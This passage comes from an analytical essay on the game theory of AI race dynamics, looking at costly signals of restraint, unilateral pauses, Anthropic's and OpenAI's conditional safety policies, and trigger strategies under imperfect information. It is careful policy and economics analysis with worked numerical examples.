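Kennedy's pledge gave up little. Bunn describes it as a halt to nuclear testing, but the wording in the State Department's history covers only tests in the atmosphere. Preparations for testing also continued. A State Department list of documents shows that officials made decisions at a meeting on 18 June about atmospheric tests overseas and about preparing a test site. An American government that intended to test again later could have made the same pledge, so in Kydd's terms the pledge was weak evidence of good intentions.

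The pledge in Kennedy's 1963 speech may have worked for other reasons. Atmospheric tests are hard to hide, so either side would have quickly noticed a breach. The United States had publicly announced ten Soviet atmospheric tests by the time it resumed testing in September 1961. The Soviet Union could also easily match the pledge. The Cuban missile crisis was over, Kennedy's advisers had informally consulted the Soviet government before the speech, and the speech also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. Khrushchev later praised the speech as a whole, so it is impossible to say how much the pledge contributed.

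Success stories also attract more attention than failures. Bunn's other main example is from 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and the Soviet Union, and then Russia, made similar cuts. But he also mentions President Biden's promise not to carry out anti-satellite tests that would create dangerous debris. By 2023, scores of countries had joined that initiative, but Russia and China had not.

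### Four ways to pay for credibility

Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. They differ in when the sender pays and in whether its later behaviour changes the bill. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply them to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer could use them as follows:

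- Tying hands: the developer pays later, and only if it breaks its word. For example, it publicly promises to test every new model before release, and loses its reputation with customers and staff if it skips a test.
- Sunk costs: it pays now, and cannot recover the money whatever it does next. It might build an expensive testing facility.
- Instalment costs: it pays later, whatever it does. It might commit itself to years of outside checks on how it uses the chips in its data centres.
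- Reducible costs: it pays now, but can recover some of the cost by behaving in the promised way. It might invest in models whose workings people can understand more easily. The investment pays off only if the developer goes on to use such models.

In Quek's experiments, all four made signals more credible when the costs were high. Reducible costs also did so when the costs were low.

Signals often combine several kinds. A developer that hires outside evaluators pays them every year and also ties its hands, because dismissing them would attract attention. A signal may also harm its sender more than intended. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner give the example of American statements about democratic AI, which could alienate partners that do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

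An expensive commitment does not necessarily show good intentions. If a testing facility costs a cooperator and an exploiter the same amount, building one distinguishes the cooperator only if it gains more from being trusted. Often the exploiter gains more, because it can betray that trust later.

### When the sender is about to become much stronger

Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme case of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it could not, a rival might start a war to prevent it from getting that AI. They use "restraint" to mean limits on how a state uses its power, not slower AI development. The same problem would arise between companies, though, if one of them expected to win outright.

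They model it as a game between state A, which will soon gain a decisive advantage, and state B:

1. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It chooses a signal that costs m.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. War costs each side c.
3. If B has not attacked, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. This is worth V_D to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. It costs B V_B, which is more than war would cost.

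Suppose that c = 10, V_D = 50 and V_B = 100, and that A uses a sunk cost. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid war. An aggressive A would accept up to 60, because it would save 10 and get a chance to gain 50. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive type also deters the restrained one, so B learns nothing from the signal. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands can remove B's reason to attack without revealing A's type. If A would lose at least 50 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive A prefers to keep it, so B has no reason to attack. Reducible costs work the same way. In each case, both types of A send the same signal, and the penalty makes them behave the same way afterwards. The signal can separate the types only in the special case where an aggressive A would rather fight a war early than gain an advantage and leave it unused.

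Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties, the first of which they call the power shift problem. Penalties that seem large today may matter little to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger, and a state's good behaviour under constraint is poor evidence of how it will behave once unconstrained. Such a state might also have little to fear from retaliation, like the winner of a race with a finish line.

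The second is the type shift problem, in which a government makes a sincere promise but later changes its mind or loses power. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how American AI policy moved from governance to deregulation within a year. Patell and Guest calculate that if a restrained A will become aggressive with probability p, B will refrain from attacking only if p is no more than c/V_B, which is 10% in the example. Their formula assumes that a newly aggressive A would exploit its advantage, but in their own game it would not if the penalty for doing so was still more than V_D. Type shift therefore most weakens signals that only show what A wants today. A large enough penalty can protect B even if A's government changes, unless the new government wants dominance more than anyone had allowed for.

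One way to create such a penalty is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that A would lose by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, that country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest consider this and similar mechanisms speculative, and very unlikely to be acceptable to the United States today.

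Their more practical answer is that partial reassurance may be enough. B may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would want to use it. In the example, B attacks only if it thinks the probability that all three are true is more than 10%. Suppose B puts the first at 40%, the second at 50% and the third at 60%. The combined probability is 12%, so B attacks. If American signals lower the third figure to 45%, the combined probability falls to 9% and B does not attack. If B were certain of the first two, the third would have to fall to 10%. The reassurance may also have to last only until B catches up.

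In Patell and Guest's game, A has nothing to exploit when it sends the signal, so an aggressive A loses nothing by waiting. In Kydd's model, an exploiter that pretends to be trustworthy gives up an immediate gain. Slowing research is more like Kydd's case, because the developer gives up some of its chance of winning the race, and this is a greater loss if it badly wants to dominate its rivals. Slowing down is therefore better evidence of good intentions than spending an equivalent amount on a testing facility, provided that rivals can see it and that it really reduces the developer's chance of winning.

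### Pausing first to persuade China

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States to use a pause as a signal. Semafor reported earlier in 2026 on the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published on 1 December, argues that the United States should not wait for an agreement:

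1. It should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to "signal seriousness to China".
2. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. Only if that fails, and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless, should the United States resume. It should then go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

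Lifland was responding to an essay by Amodei, who considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland agrees that the United States must not simply let China win. But he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone cannot last long enough.

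"Seriousness" here mainly means how dangerous the United States thinks AI is. A government that expects great benefits and little danger would think it was giving up a lot by pausing, while one that fears a catastrophe would think it was giving up much less and might even prefer to pause. A pause could therefore show China that American leaders prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, as players in a stag hunt do. It would reveal less about what those leaders would do with superintelligence once they knew how to control it, which is the question Patell and Guest ask.

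Lifland's estimates also suggest that some forms of restraint would be much weaker signals than others. His group's modelling suggests that delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The group also modelled a rule that a developer must wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. If the developer kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A rival that accepted these figures should learn little from the six-week delay, because the developer would give up far less than it would by pausing all AI research and development.

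This makes Lifland's pause a much larger first step than Osgood would have recommended. In Kydd's model, a player with little trust in its rival should start with low stakes. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* is closer to Osgood's approach. It proposes a phased, reciprocal slowdown of frontier releases, modelled on arms-control agreements that relied on ceilings, timetables and verification. Lifland can answer that a pause would allow more time for safety work even if it persuaded nobody. If he is right about the danger, that is a good reason to pause, but it does not depend on China's response.

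The plan also requires the United States to judge China's intentions after pausing. A Chinese government that meant to race would have good reason to negotiate slowly and appear interested while its companies caught up, but one that wanted a deal might also negotiate slowly. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that China spent the year closing the gap, building a rival governance body and promoting open-source models. China could do all of this whether or not it was willing to slow down, so these activities do not reveal its intentions either.

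### Weakness, publicity or necessity

Even a sincere and expensive pause may fail to reassure a rival that finds another explanation for it. For example, the developer may have had to pause because it was short of chips or a regulator ordered it to. Suppose there was a 50% chance that B would have had to pause anyway. In the earlier example, the probability of seeing a pause then rises from 90% to 95% for a cooperator, and from 30% to 65% for an exploiter. After seeing a pause, A's belief that B is a cooperator increases from 50% to only 59%, too low for A to hold back. B could help by showing that it was able to continue, but that might require revealing technical secrets.

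Rivals may also suspect that restraint is a form of publicity. A 2026 analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's call for an internationally coordinated slowdown as part of a longer effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. Delayed releases can be interpreted the same way. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, it also published a 244-page report on the model and gave selected partners access to it, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The company gave up sales to the public, but the report also advertised the model.

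Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, rejects critics' accusation that supporters of AI regulation are advertising their products or trying to write rules that favour their own companies. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he writes that he believes every signatory he knows is sincere. He may well be right, but his confidence comes from knowing them personally. A rival company or a foreign government cannot check their sincerity, and would expect insincere signatories to claim to be sincere too.

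Foreign governments may also misjudge who is sending a signal. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. Observers who think this way might mistake one company's pause for a change in American policy, or dismiss it because the government had not paused. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recommend that governments discuss costly signals in dialogues with competitor nations and rehearse them in simulated crises, so that each side learns what the other's actions mean.

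The third reading is weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations recalls that the Columbus Dispatch called Kennedy's 1963 speech an "appeasement cue". A rival that sees weakness may race even if it believes the developer has good intentions, because it expects no retaliation. Kennedy guarded against this by making his pledge conditional on what other states did, and Lifland's plan includes a return to development if negotiations fail. But the easier it is to resume development, the less a developer gives up by pausing, and the more willing an exploiter will be to pause too.

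## The view that one developer's restraint only changes who leads

A pause can persuade only rivals that are willing to slow down too. If rivals carry on, the developer that paused falls behind, another company takes the lead, and the frontier advances much as it would have anyway. Someone who objects to one company slowing down alone for this reason may still think that the race is dangerous and that everyone should slow down together.

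### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone

According to Futurism, Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training, and not to release, any AI system for which it could not guarantee proper safeguards. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, and that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful companies could no longer contribute to safety work. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

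Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In a later essay about AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It also said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If that is sincere, Anthropic prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so it is not in the game called deadlock.

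Anthropic's old promise was less binding than it seemed. It looked like a way of tying hands, since Anthropic would lose its reputation by breaking it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time. Earlier versions even warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A rival that had read those versions should never have counted on Anthropic to pause alone.

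*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that some of the old commitments survive only as recommendations to the whole industry. In their place, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
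| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise to match careful competitors resembles tit for tat, because Anthropic answers restraint with restraint. But the table has no row for a close race in which one competitor is careless, and Anthropic promises no delay in that case. It also promises none if it cannot tell how far ahead it is or how careful the others are. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and kept those words in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. A rival can't rely on a promise to consider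 something, and Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

### What a lead can buy

Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B and both advance at the same speed. If A pauses for two months, it is still ahead by one month. If it pauses for a year, B overtakes it after three months and is nine months ahead when A starts again. Slowing down uses up the lead more gradually than pausing, so at half speed A would stay ahead for six months.

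These gaps matter more when progress is fast. Felstead cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, if A leads by three months, its models can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as B's can. If A then paused for a year, B's models could handle tasks nearly five times as long as A's.

The next table shows how much later the frontier reaches a given capability if different groups of developers pause for a year.

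| Who pauses | Delay to the frontier | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B | none | A |
| A | 3 months | B |
| A and B | 6 months | C |
| A, B and C | 12 months | A |

A follower's pause does not change who leads. When the leader pauses, it delays the frontier, but only by as much as its lead over the nearest developer that carries on. The last nine months of A's solitary pause only put A further behind. So the view is right about long pauses but underrates short ones.

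Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead fits this arithmetic. If a company in A's position made the same promise and regarded any lead of more than a month as significant, it would wait for two months and then resume. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model does the opposite, letting its follower catch up in the hope that both will then go slowly. The length of A's delay would depend on its lead rather than on how long the safety work takes. If A needed six months to show that its model was safe, it would still resume after two.

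In the table, B, C and D advance at the same speed whatever A does. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that stops should slow the field somewhat. Suppose the others move 10% more slowly while A pauses, because they have less to copy and less to fear. After a year, the frontier is then 4.2 months behind where it would have been without the pause, instead of three. A company that claims its lead strongly influences its rivals cannot also claim that they would carry on unchanged without it.

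### Race to the top

A lead is worth keeping only if the company can do some good with it. If A is careful and B is not, B will still build its risky system about three months after A builds a safer one. A has to use those months to prepare defences or use its position to change how B behaves.

Amodei believes that a leading company can do the latter through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He means that Anthropic should show that responsible practices are possible and let market-like forces push other companies to adopt them, rather than rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this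 from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

In the stage game, this lowers T, the temptation payoff, because a company that cuts corners loses good engineers to one that does not. It also raises S, the payoff to a careful company whose rivals race, because that company gains the engineers. Amodei gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that cost less than the staff they attract are worth. It is less plausible for slowing down, because a company that slows down loses the position it is competing for. Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's better safeguards, but that promise does not commit it to delay.

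Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, replied that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which induces other companies to do both. He thinks this is a bad bargain because Anthropic's "top" is still far from safe enough. He likes the recruiting mechanism, but he worries that candidates may name X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much X matters.

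Whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier raises the risk of a catastrophe overall depends on how much risk it adds by bringing dangerous systems forward and how much its example removes, and nobody has measured either. Suppose that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points. If Anthropic brings dangerous systems forward by six months, its example has to lower that chance by more than one point to reduce the risk overall. If it brings them forward by two years, its example has to lower the chance by more than four points.

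Mowshowitz also points to a footnote in which Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. This may be the weakest point in the case against pausing alone. If a company in second place keeps most of its influence, it loses little by pausing for longer than its lead. The case is stronger if influence disappears quickly as a company falls behind, so that one a year behind the leader can no longer attract the best researchers or study the most dangerous models.

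Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. The promise is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's remark that stopping would help no one, unless Anthropic would stop simply to avoid taking part. By November 2026 Amodei thought the industry needed to slow down, and he proposed legislation to slow it and described unilateral steps by Anthropic.

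Felstead observes that each frontier developer might believe itself more careful than the others and conclude, by the argument for staying ahead, that it should keep going. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five race as they would if none of them cared.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI had already written similar reasoning into its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. It announced the revised version in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

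- It must first confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed.
- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the new version appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, which gives some idea of how much computing power a careless rival could save.

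The clause works somewhat like a trigger strategy. OpenAI keeps strict safeguards until a rival releases a dangerous system without them, and then it may relax its own. A rival that foresees this has less to gain from skipping safeguards, because its advantage will not last. But the word "may" makes the threat uncertain, and the conditions make the response slower and milder than in a grim trigger. Retaliation would also expose the public to two less protected systems instead of one. The clause therefore protects OpenAI from losing customers better than it deters rivals.

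The requirement to confirm the facts is still valuable, because trigger strategies are vulnerable to false alarms. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each has a 5% chance per year of wrongly appearing to have released a dangerous system without safeguards. The chance of at least one false alarm is 19% in a year and 64% over five years. None of the four conditions commits OpenAI to restore its old requirements if the rival reforms, whereas a tit-for-tat strategy would restore them automatically.

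If several developers adopt clauses that let them relax their safeguards when rivals do, one company's lapse can spread. Suppose A relaxes its safeguards without provocation, B does so once one rival has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. All five then end up relaxing their safeguards, although E would not have responded to A alone. If B also waited for two rivals, nobody would follow A. A small change in one company's policy can therefore determine whether the rest of the industry keeps its safeguards.

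OpenAI's last two conditions should limit the damage, but both have a weakness. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10 and everyone starts at 10. If a rival drops to 4, OpenAI may drop to 5 and still be more protective. The rival has lost most of its advantage, so it may drop to 3, and OpenAI may follow it to 4. Checking that each adjustment adds little to the overall risk doesn't help much either. Each company measures its own step against a world its rivals have already made more dangerous, so many steps that pass the test can add up to a large increase in risk.

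### Why the number of developers matters

If each rival independently answers restraint with restraint 90% of the time, two rivals will both do so 81% of the time, five will all do so 59% of the time, and ten will all do so 35% of the time. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions takes effect only if there is strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. The promise is therefore less likely to take effect as more companies reach the frontier.

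If each of five rivals independently had a 10% chance of defecting, an average of 4.5 would still hold back. If they all had strict trigger clauses, a single defection would end everyone's restraint, so there would be a 41% chance that none held back. Real developers' decisions are not independent even without such clauses. Developers hear the same news and answer to some of the same investors and governments, so they are more likely to all hold back or all race.

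A pause requires cooperation only from rivals close enough to overtake the leader while it lasts. If two of the five are within six months of the leader and the other three are 18 months behind, only the closest two could overtake it during a one-year pause, so the relevant figure is 81%. All five could do so during a two-year pause, so the figure falls to 59%. A short pause therefore needs fewer companies to cooperate than a long one, and it uses up less of the leader's advantage.

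Han and colleagues extended their race model to any number of developers, N. In the version with a near finish, they apply the earlier test of risk dominance across all the possible mixtures of safe and unsafe rivals. The safe developer gets 1/N of the prize, from the one mixture in which all are safe. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize if it is the only one, half if there are two, and so on. With s as the speed of unsafe work and d as the risk of disaster, as before, safety spreads when

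1/N > (1 − d) × s × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N).

With two developers and s = 1.5, this gives the earlier threshold of 78%. The threshold rises to 88% with three developers, 94% with five and 98% with ten. However many developers there are, they would all be better off if they all acted safely at any risk above 33%. Five developers therefore abandon safety and end up worse off at any risk between 33% and 94%.

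As with two developers, conditional safety does not change these thresholds. In the larger game it is a very strict trigger strategy, because a conditionally safe developer works safely only if everyone in the group did so in the previous round.

When the finish is distant, the number of developers matters for another reason. They divide a market of fixed size, but each pays the full cost of safety. If the market is worth 6 per round, safety costs 1 and nobody detects unsafe work, two developers earn 2 each if both are safe and 3 each if both are unsafe. Five developers earn 0.2 each if all are safe and 1.2 each if all are unsafe. Two developers therefore gain from both being safe only if the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, and five gain from all being safe only if it exceeds 83%.

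Under Han and colleagues' formula, conditional safety would spread in this example at any risk above 17%, whether there are two developers or five. But the formula again leaves out the risk that a conditionally safe developer runs once it starts to work unsafely. Including that risk raises the threshold to the same 33% for two developers and 83% for five. Having many competitors would be less of an obstacle if the market grew as more companies entered, or if customers paid extra for safety.

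### When some developers have more influence than others

In these versions of the model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers in networks, where each competes only with its neighbours and tends to copy those that earn more. The only strategies are always safe and always unsafe, with no conditional one.

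Placing developers in a network made little difference when they all had the same number of neighbours, but it mattered in scale-free networks, where most developers have a few rivals and a few, called hubs, have very many. There, unsafe development became much less common when the finish was near, although it did not disappear. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the best-connected developers permanently safe. With a near finish and a disaster risk of 50%, a small number of them moved much of the population towards safety. With a distant finish, making only the largest hub safe, out of about a thousand developers, was usually enough to make everyone safe, including in cases where the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

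This is the nearest thing in the formal literature to Amodei's Race to the Top, since one prominent company changes the rest by example. But the hubs are influential because their earnings are totalled over many contests, which makes them look successful to their neighbours. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, most of the effect disappeared. Developers in this model also differ in how many rivals they have, not in how advanced their technology is, so it cannot show what happens when a developer with a technological lead slows down.

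The few companies at the frontier nearly all compete with one another, so they resemble the fully connected population, where nobody has this special influence. A large developer's example might have more influence on the many smaller companies that compete with it in some market and look to it for ideas. Those companies are also the least able to take the lead while it pauses.

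## How much depends on seeing what rivals do

A developer can reciprocate its rivals' restraint only if it knows they are holding back. Most of the models so far assume that it finds out immediately and without error, but real developers find out late, and some of what they hear is wrong.

### Retaliating when nobody has cheated

Tit for tat works badly when developers misread each other's moves. Suppose two developers use it in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each misreads the other's last move one time in a hundred. The first misreading sets off the cycle of retaliation described earlier. Later misreadings sometimes end the cycle and sometimes make it worse. In the long run, both hold back together only a quarter of the time, and each averages 2.25 per period instead of 3. Rarer misreadings delay this decline but don't change the long-run average.

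More forgiving developers do much better. If each ignores one apparent breach in five, they average 2.96, because forgiving once can end a cycle of retaliation. But too much forgiveness encourages cheating. A developer gains 2 by racing once and loses 3 if its rival retaliates in the next period. With δ = 0.9, the threat of retaliation deters racing only if the rival ignores no more than about a quarter of breaches.

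Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel with the same problem. Each firm agrees to produce less than it could, but sees only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that demand has fallen. In their equilibrium, firms keep to the agreement until the price falls below a trigger level. They then all compete fully for a fixed number of periods before returning to the agreement.

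No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms cannot skip a price war on the grounds that nobody cheated, because a firm that expected the others to skip it would start cheating.

Among AI developers, the equivalent of the low price could be an alarm raised by an unexpectedly good model from a rival. The rival may have broken the truce, or it may have found a better method. Suppose an alarm occurs in 10% of the years in which both developers hold back and in 70% of the years in which one of them races. After an alarm, both race for a fixed period. Suppose also that δ = 0.9. A developer that cheats by racing gains 2 immediately and makes an alarm 60 percentage points more likely.

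| Length of retaliation | Expected later loss from cheating | Deters cheating? | Value of the truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.99 | no | – |
| 2 years | 1.75 | no | – |
| 3 years | 2.35 | yes | 26.1 |
| For ever | 5.68 | yes | 20.5 |

Without false alarms, the truce would be worth 30. The shortest retaliation that deters racing lasts three years, and the developers lose much less under it than under a grim trigger. They still spend about 23% of their time racing, although neither has broken the truce. If racing set off the alarm only 30% of the time, no length of retaliation would deter it.

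The cartel has one advantage over AI developers, which is that all its members see the same price and so know when a price war should begin and end. A developer that hears a private rumour about a rival doesn't know whether the rival has also heard a rumour about it. When the developer retaliates, the rival may mistake the retaliation for an unprovoked breach.

### Where the race stops if everyone can see

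*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies delayed rather than false information. Two firms advance at the same constant speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The hazard rate depends on how advanced the leader is, and the danger ends when both have stopped. The firms then keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 20% a year, while the hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles every two years, reaching 20% after four years. At that point, a firm whose rival had already stopped would stop too, because continuing would put all its future profit at risk at least as fast as it increased that profit. If both firms are still racing, either can end the race by stopping, since the other will see this and follow at once. Each prefers that to continuing,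 so both stop.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that a ceiling of this kind holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. It is the level at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival would advance no further. In a race, that belief overstates the profit from continuing, so the ceiling is higher than the firms would like. The ceiling rises further when profits depend more on being ahead. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop.

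In the example, the firms run a 35% chance of disaster before they reach the ceiling. If each firm's progress also lowers its rival's profit at a rate of 10% a year, both would rather stop together after two years, when the chance of disaster is 13%. But if one firm stopped then, the other would continue alone until the fourth year.

The result also depends on the danger ending when development does. If models already built keep creating risk, stopping protects a firm only from further increases in that risk. With a discount rate of 30% a year, the firms in the example would then race for about six years instead of four. If the hazard were severe but no longer rising, they would not stop at all, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as having "nothing left to lose".

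AI companies can restart a paused training run, but the model assumes they can't. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume, because threats to resume could keep a race going beyond it. The same threats could also support an earlier stop, as in the repeated games above.

### Why each firm wants to stop second

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues.

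The next table keeps the profit and discount rates but sets the hazard at a constant 25% a year, high enough that each firm would stop at once if the other did. Stopping together is worth 3.33 years of current profit to each firm, and racing forever is worth 2.22. The last column gives the value to a firm of continuing to race after its rival has stopped, then stopping when the news arrives.

| Average delay | Stopping first | Stopping second |
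|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.96 | 3.03 |
| 2.5 years | 2.22 | 3.11 |
| 1 year | 2.63 | 3.21 |
| 3 months | 3.08 | 3.30 |

When the average delay is longer than 2.5 years, a firm does worse by stopping first than by racing for ever. If each firm expects the other to race until it sees its rival stop, neither stops, and disaster is eventually certain. This is the worst equilibrium but not the only one, because both firms could still stop on a date they both expected.

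When the delay is shorter, the firms always stop eventually. But stopping second is better than stopping first, because the second firm keeps a permanent lead, so each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. The advantage of holding out shrinks as the delay shortens, from 1.07 years of profit when the average delay is five years to 0.21 when it is three months, and the firms overshoot the ceiling by less.

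In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium only if news is much slower, with an average delay of 15 times the expected time to disaster. The firms in that example discount the future only lightly relative to the risk of disaster, so stopping is worthwhile even if the rival notices very late. The effect of delay therefore depends heavily on how patient companies are, which nobody outside them knows.

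### Doubting that a rival will ever stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival is the "crazy type" mentioned earlier, which never stops whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the probability that the rival is rational. With the numbers above and an average delay of two years, there are three zones:

- Below 78%, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational.
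- From 78% to 88%, two rational firms may stop together at once or race for ever. Stopping together works only if each expects it, because neither is willing to go first.
- Above 88%, a firm would stop first rather than face endless racing. At 95% trust, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most 14%.

When firms learn sooner what their rivals do, a firm needs less trust to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, which can destroy an agreement to stop together. The table shows both effects when trust is 75%. The first two columns assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date, and the next two assume that it races until it sees the other firm stop.

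| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.88 | 2.85 | 1.91 | 2.22 | They may stop together or race for ever |
| 2 years | 2.88 | 2.91 | 2.12 | 2.22 | They race for ever |
| 1 year | 2.88 | 2.96 | 2.35 | 2.22 | At most a 32% chance that two rational firms race for ever |

When the average delay in seeing what a rival does is four years, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped takes so long that a firm does better to trust it and stop. At two years, each firm would rather wait for proof, but news is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile, so nobody stops. At one year, stopping first is worthwhile. In this example, firms no longer stop early once the average delay falls below about 2.6 years, but early stopping becomes possible again at about 1.5 years.

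Even instant news of what rivals do does not help if trust is below 38%. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, that threshold is only about 5%, again because their firms have much more to gain from stopping.

### How long a secret model can stay secret

In *Racing to Ruin*, developers learn late that a rival has stopped. For developers that have agreed to go slowly, learning late that a rival has sped up may matter more. Fudenberg and Koh examine this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the paper about pacing along a safety line. They assume that a company deploys each model a fixed time L after building it. Until then, its rival cannot see the model, and the model brings neither profit nor danger.

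This calculation uses the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the line. A firm that starts to race gets the following payoff, counted from the day its first faster model comes out.

- For a time L, the rival has not yet reacted and its deployed models advance at half speed. The racing firm's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard reduce its value at 3 + 0.9 = 3.9, so on balance it shrinks at 2.4.
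- After that the rival races too. Profit grows at only 2 − 1 = 1, so its value shrinks at 2.9. But the firm keeps a lead of 0.5L, which multiplies its profit by e^(0.5L).

Adding the two parts gives

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(0.5L) × e^(−2.9L) / 2.9 = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

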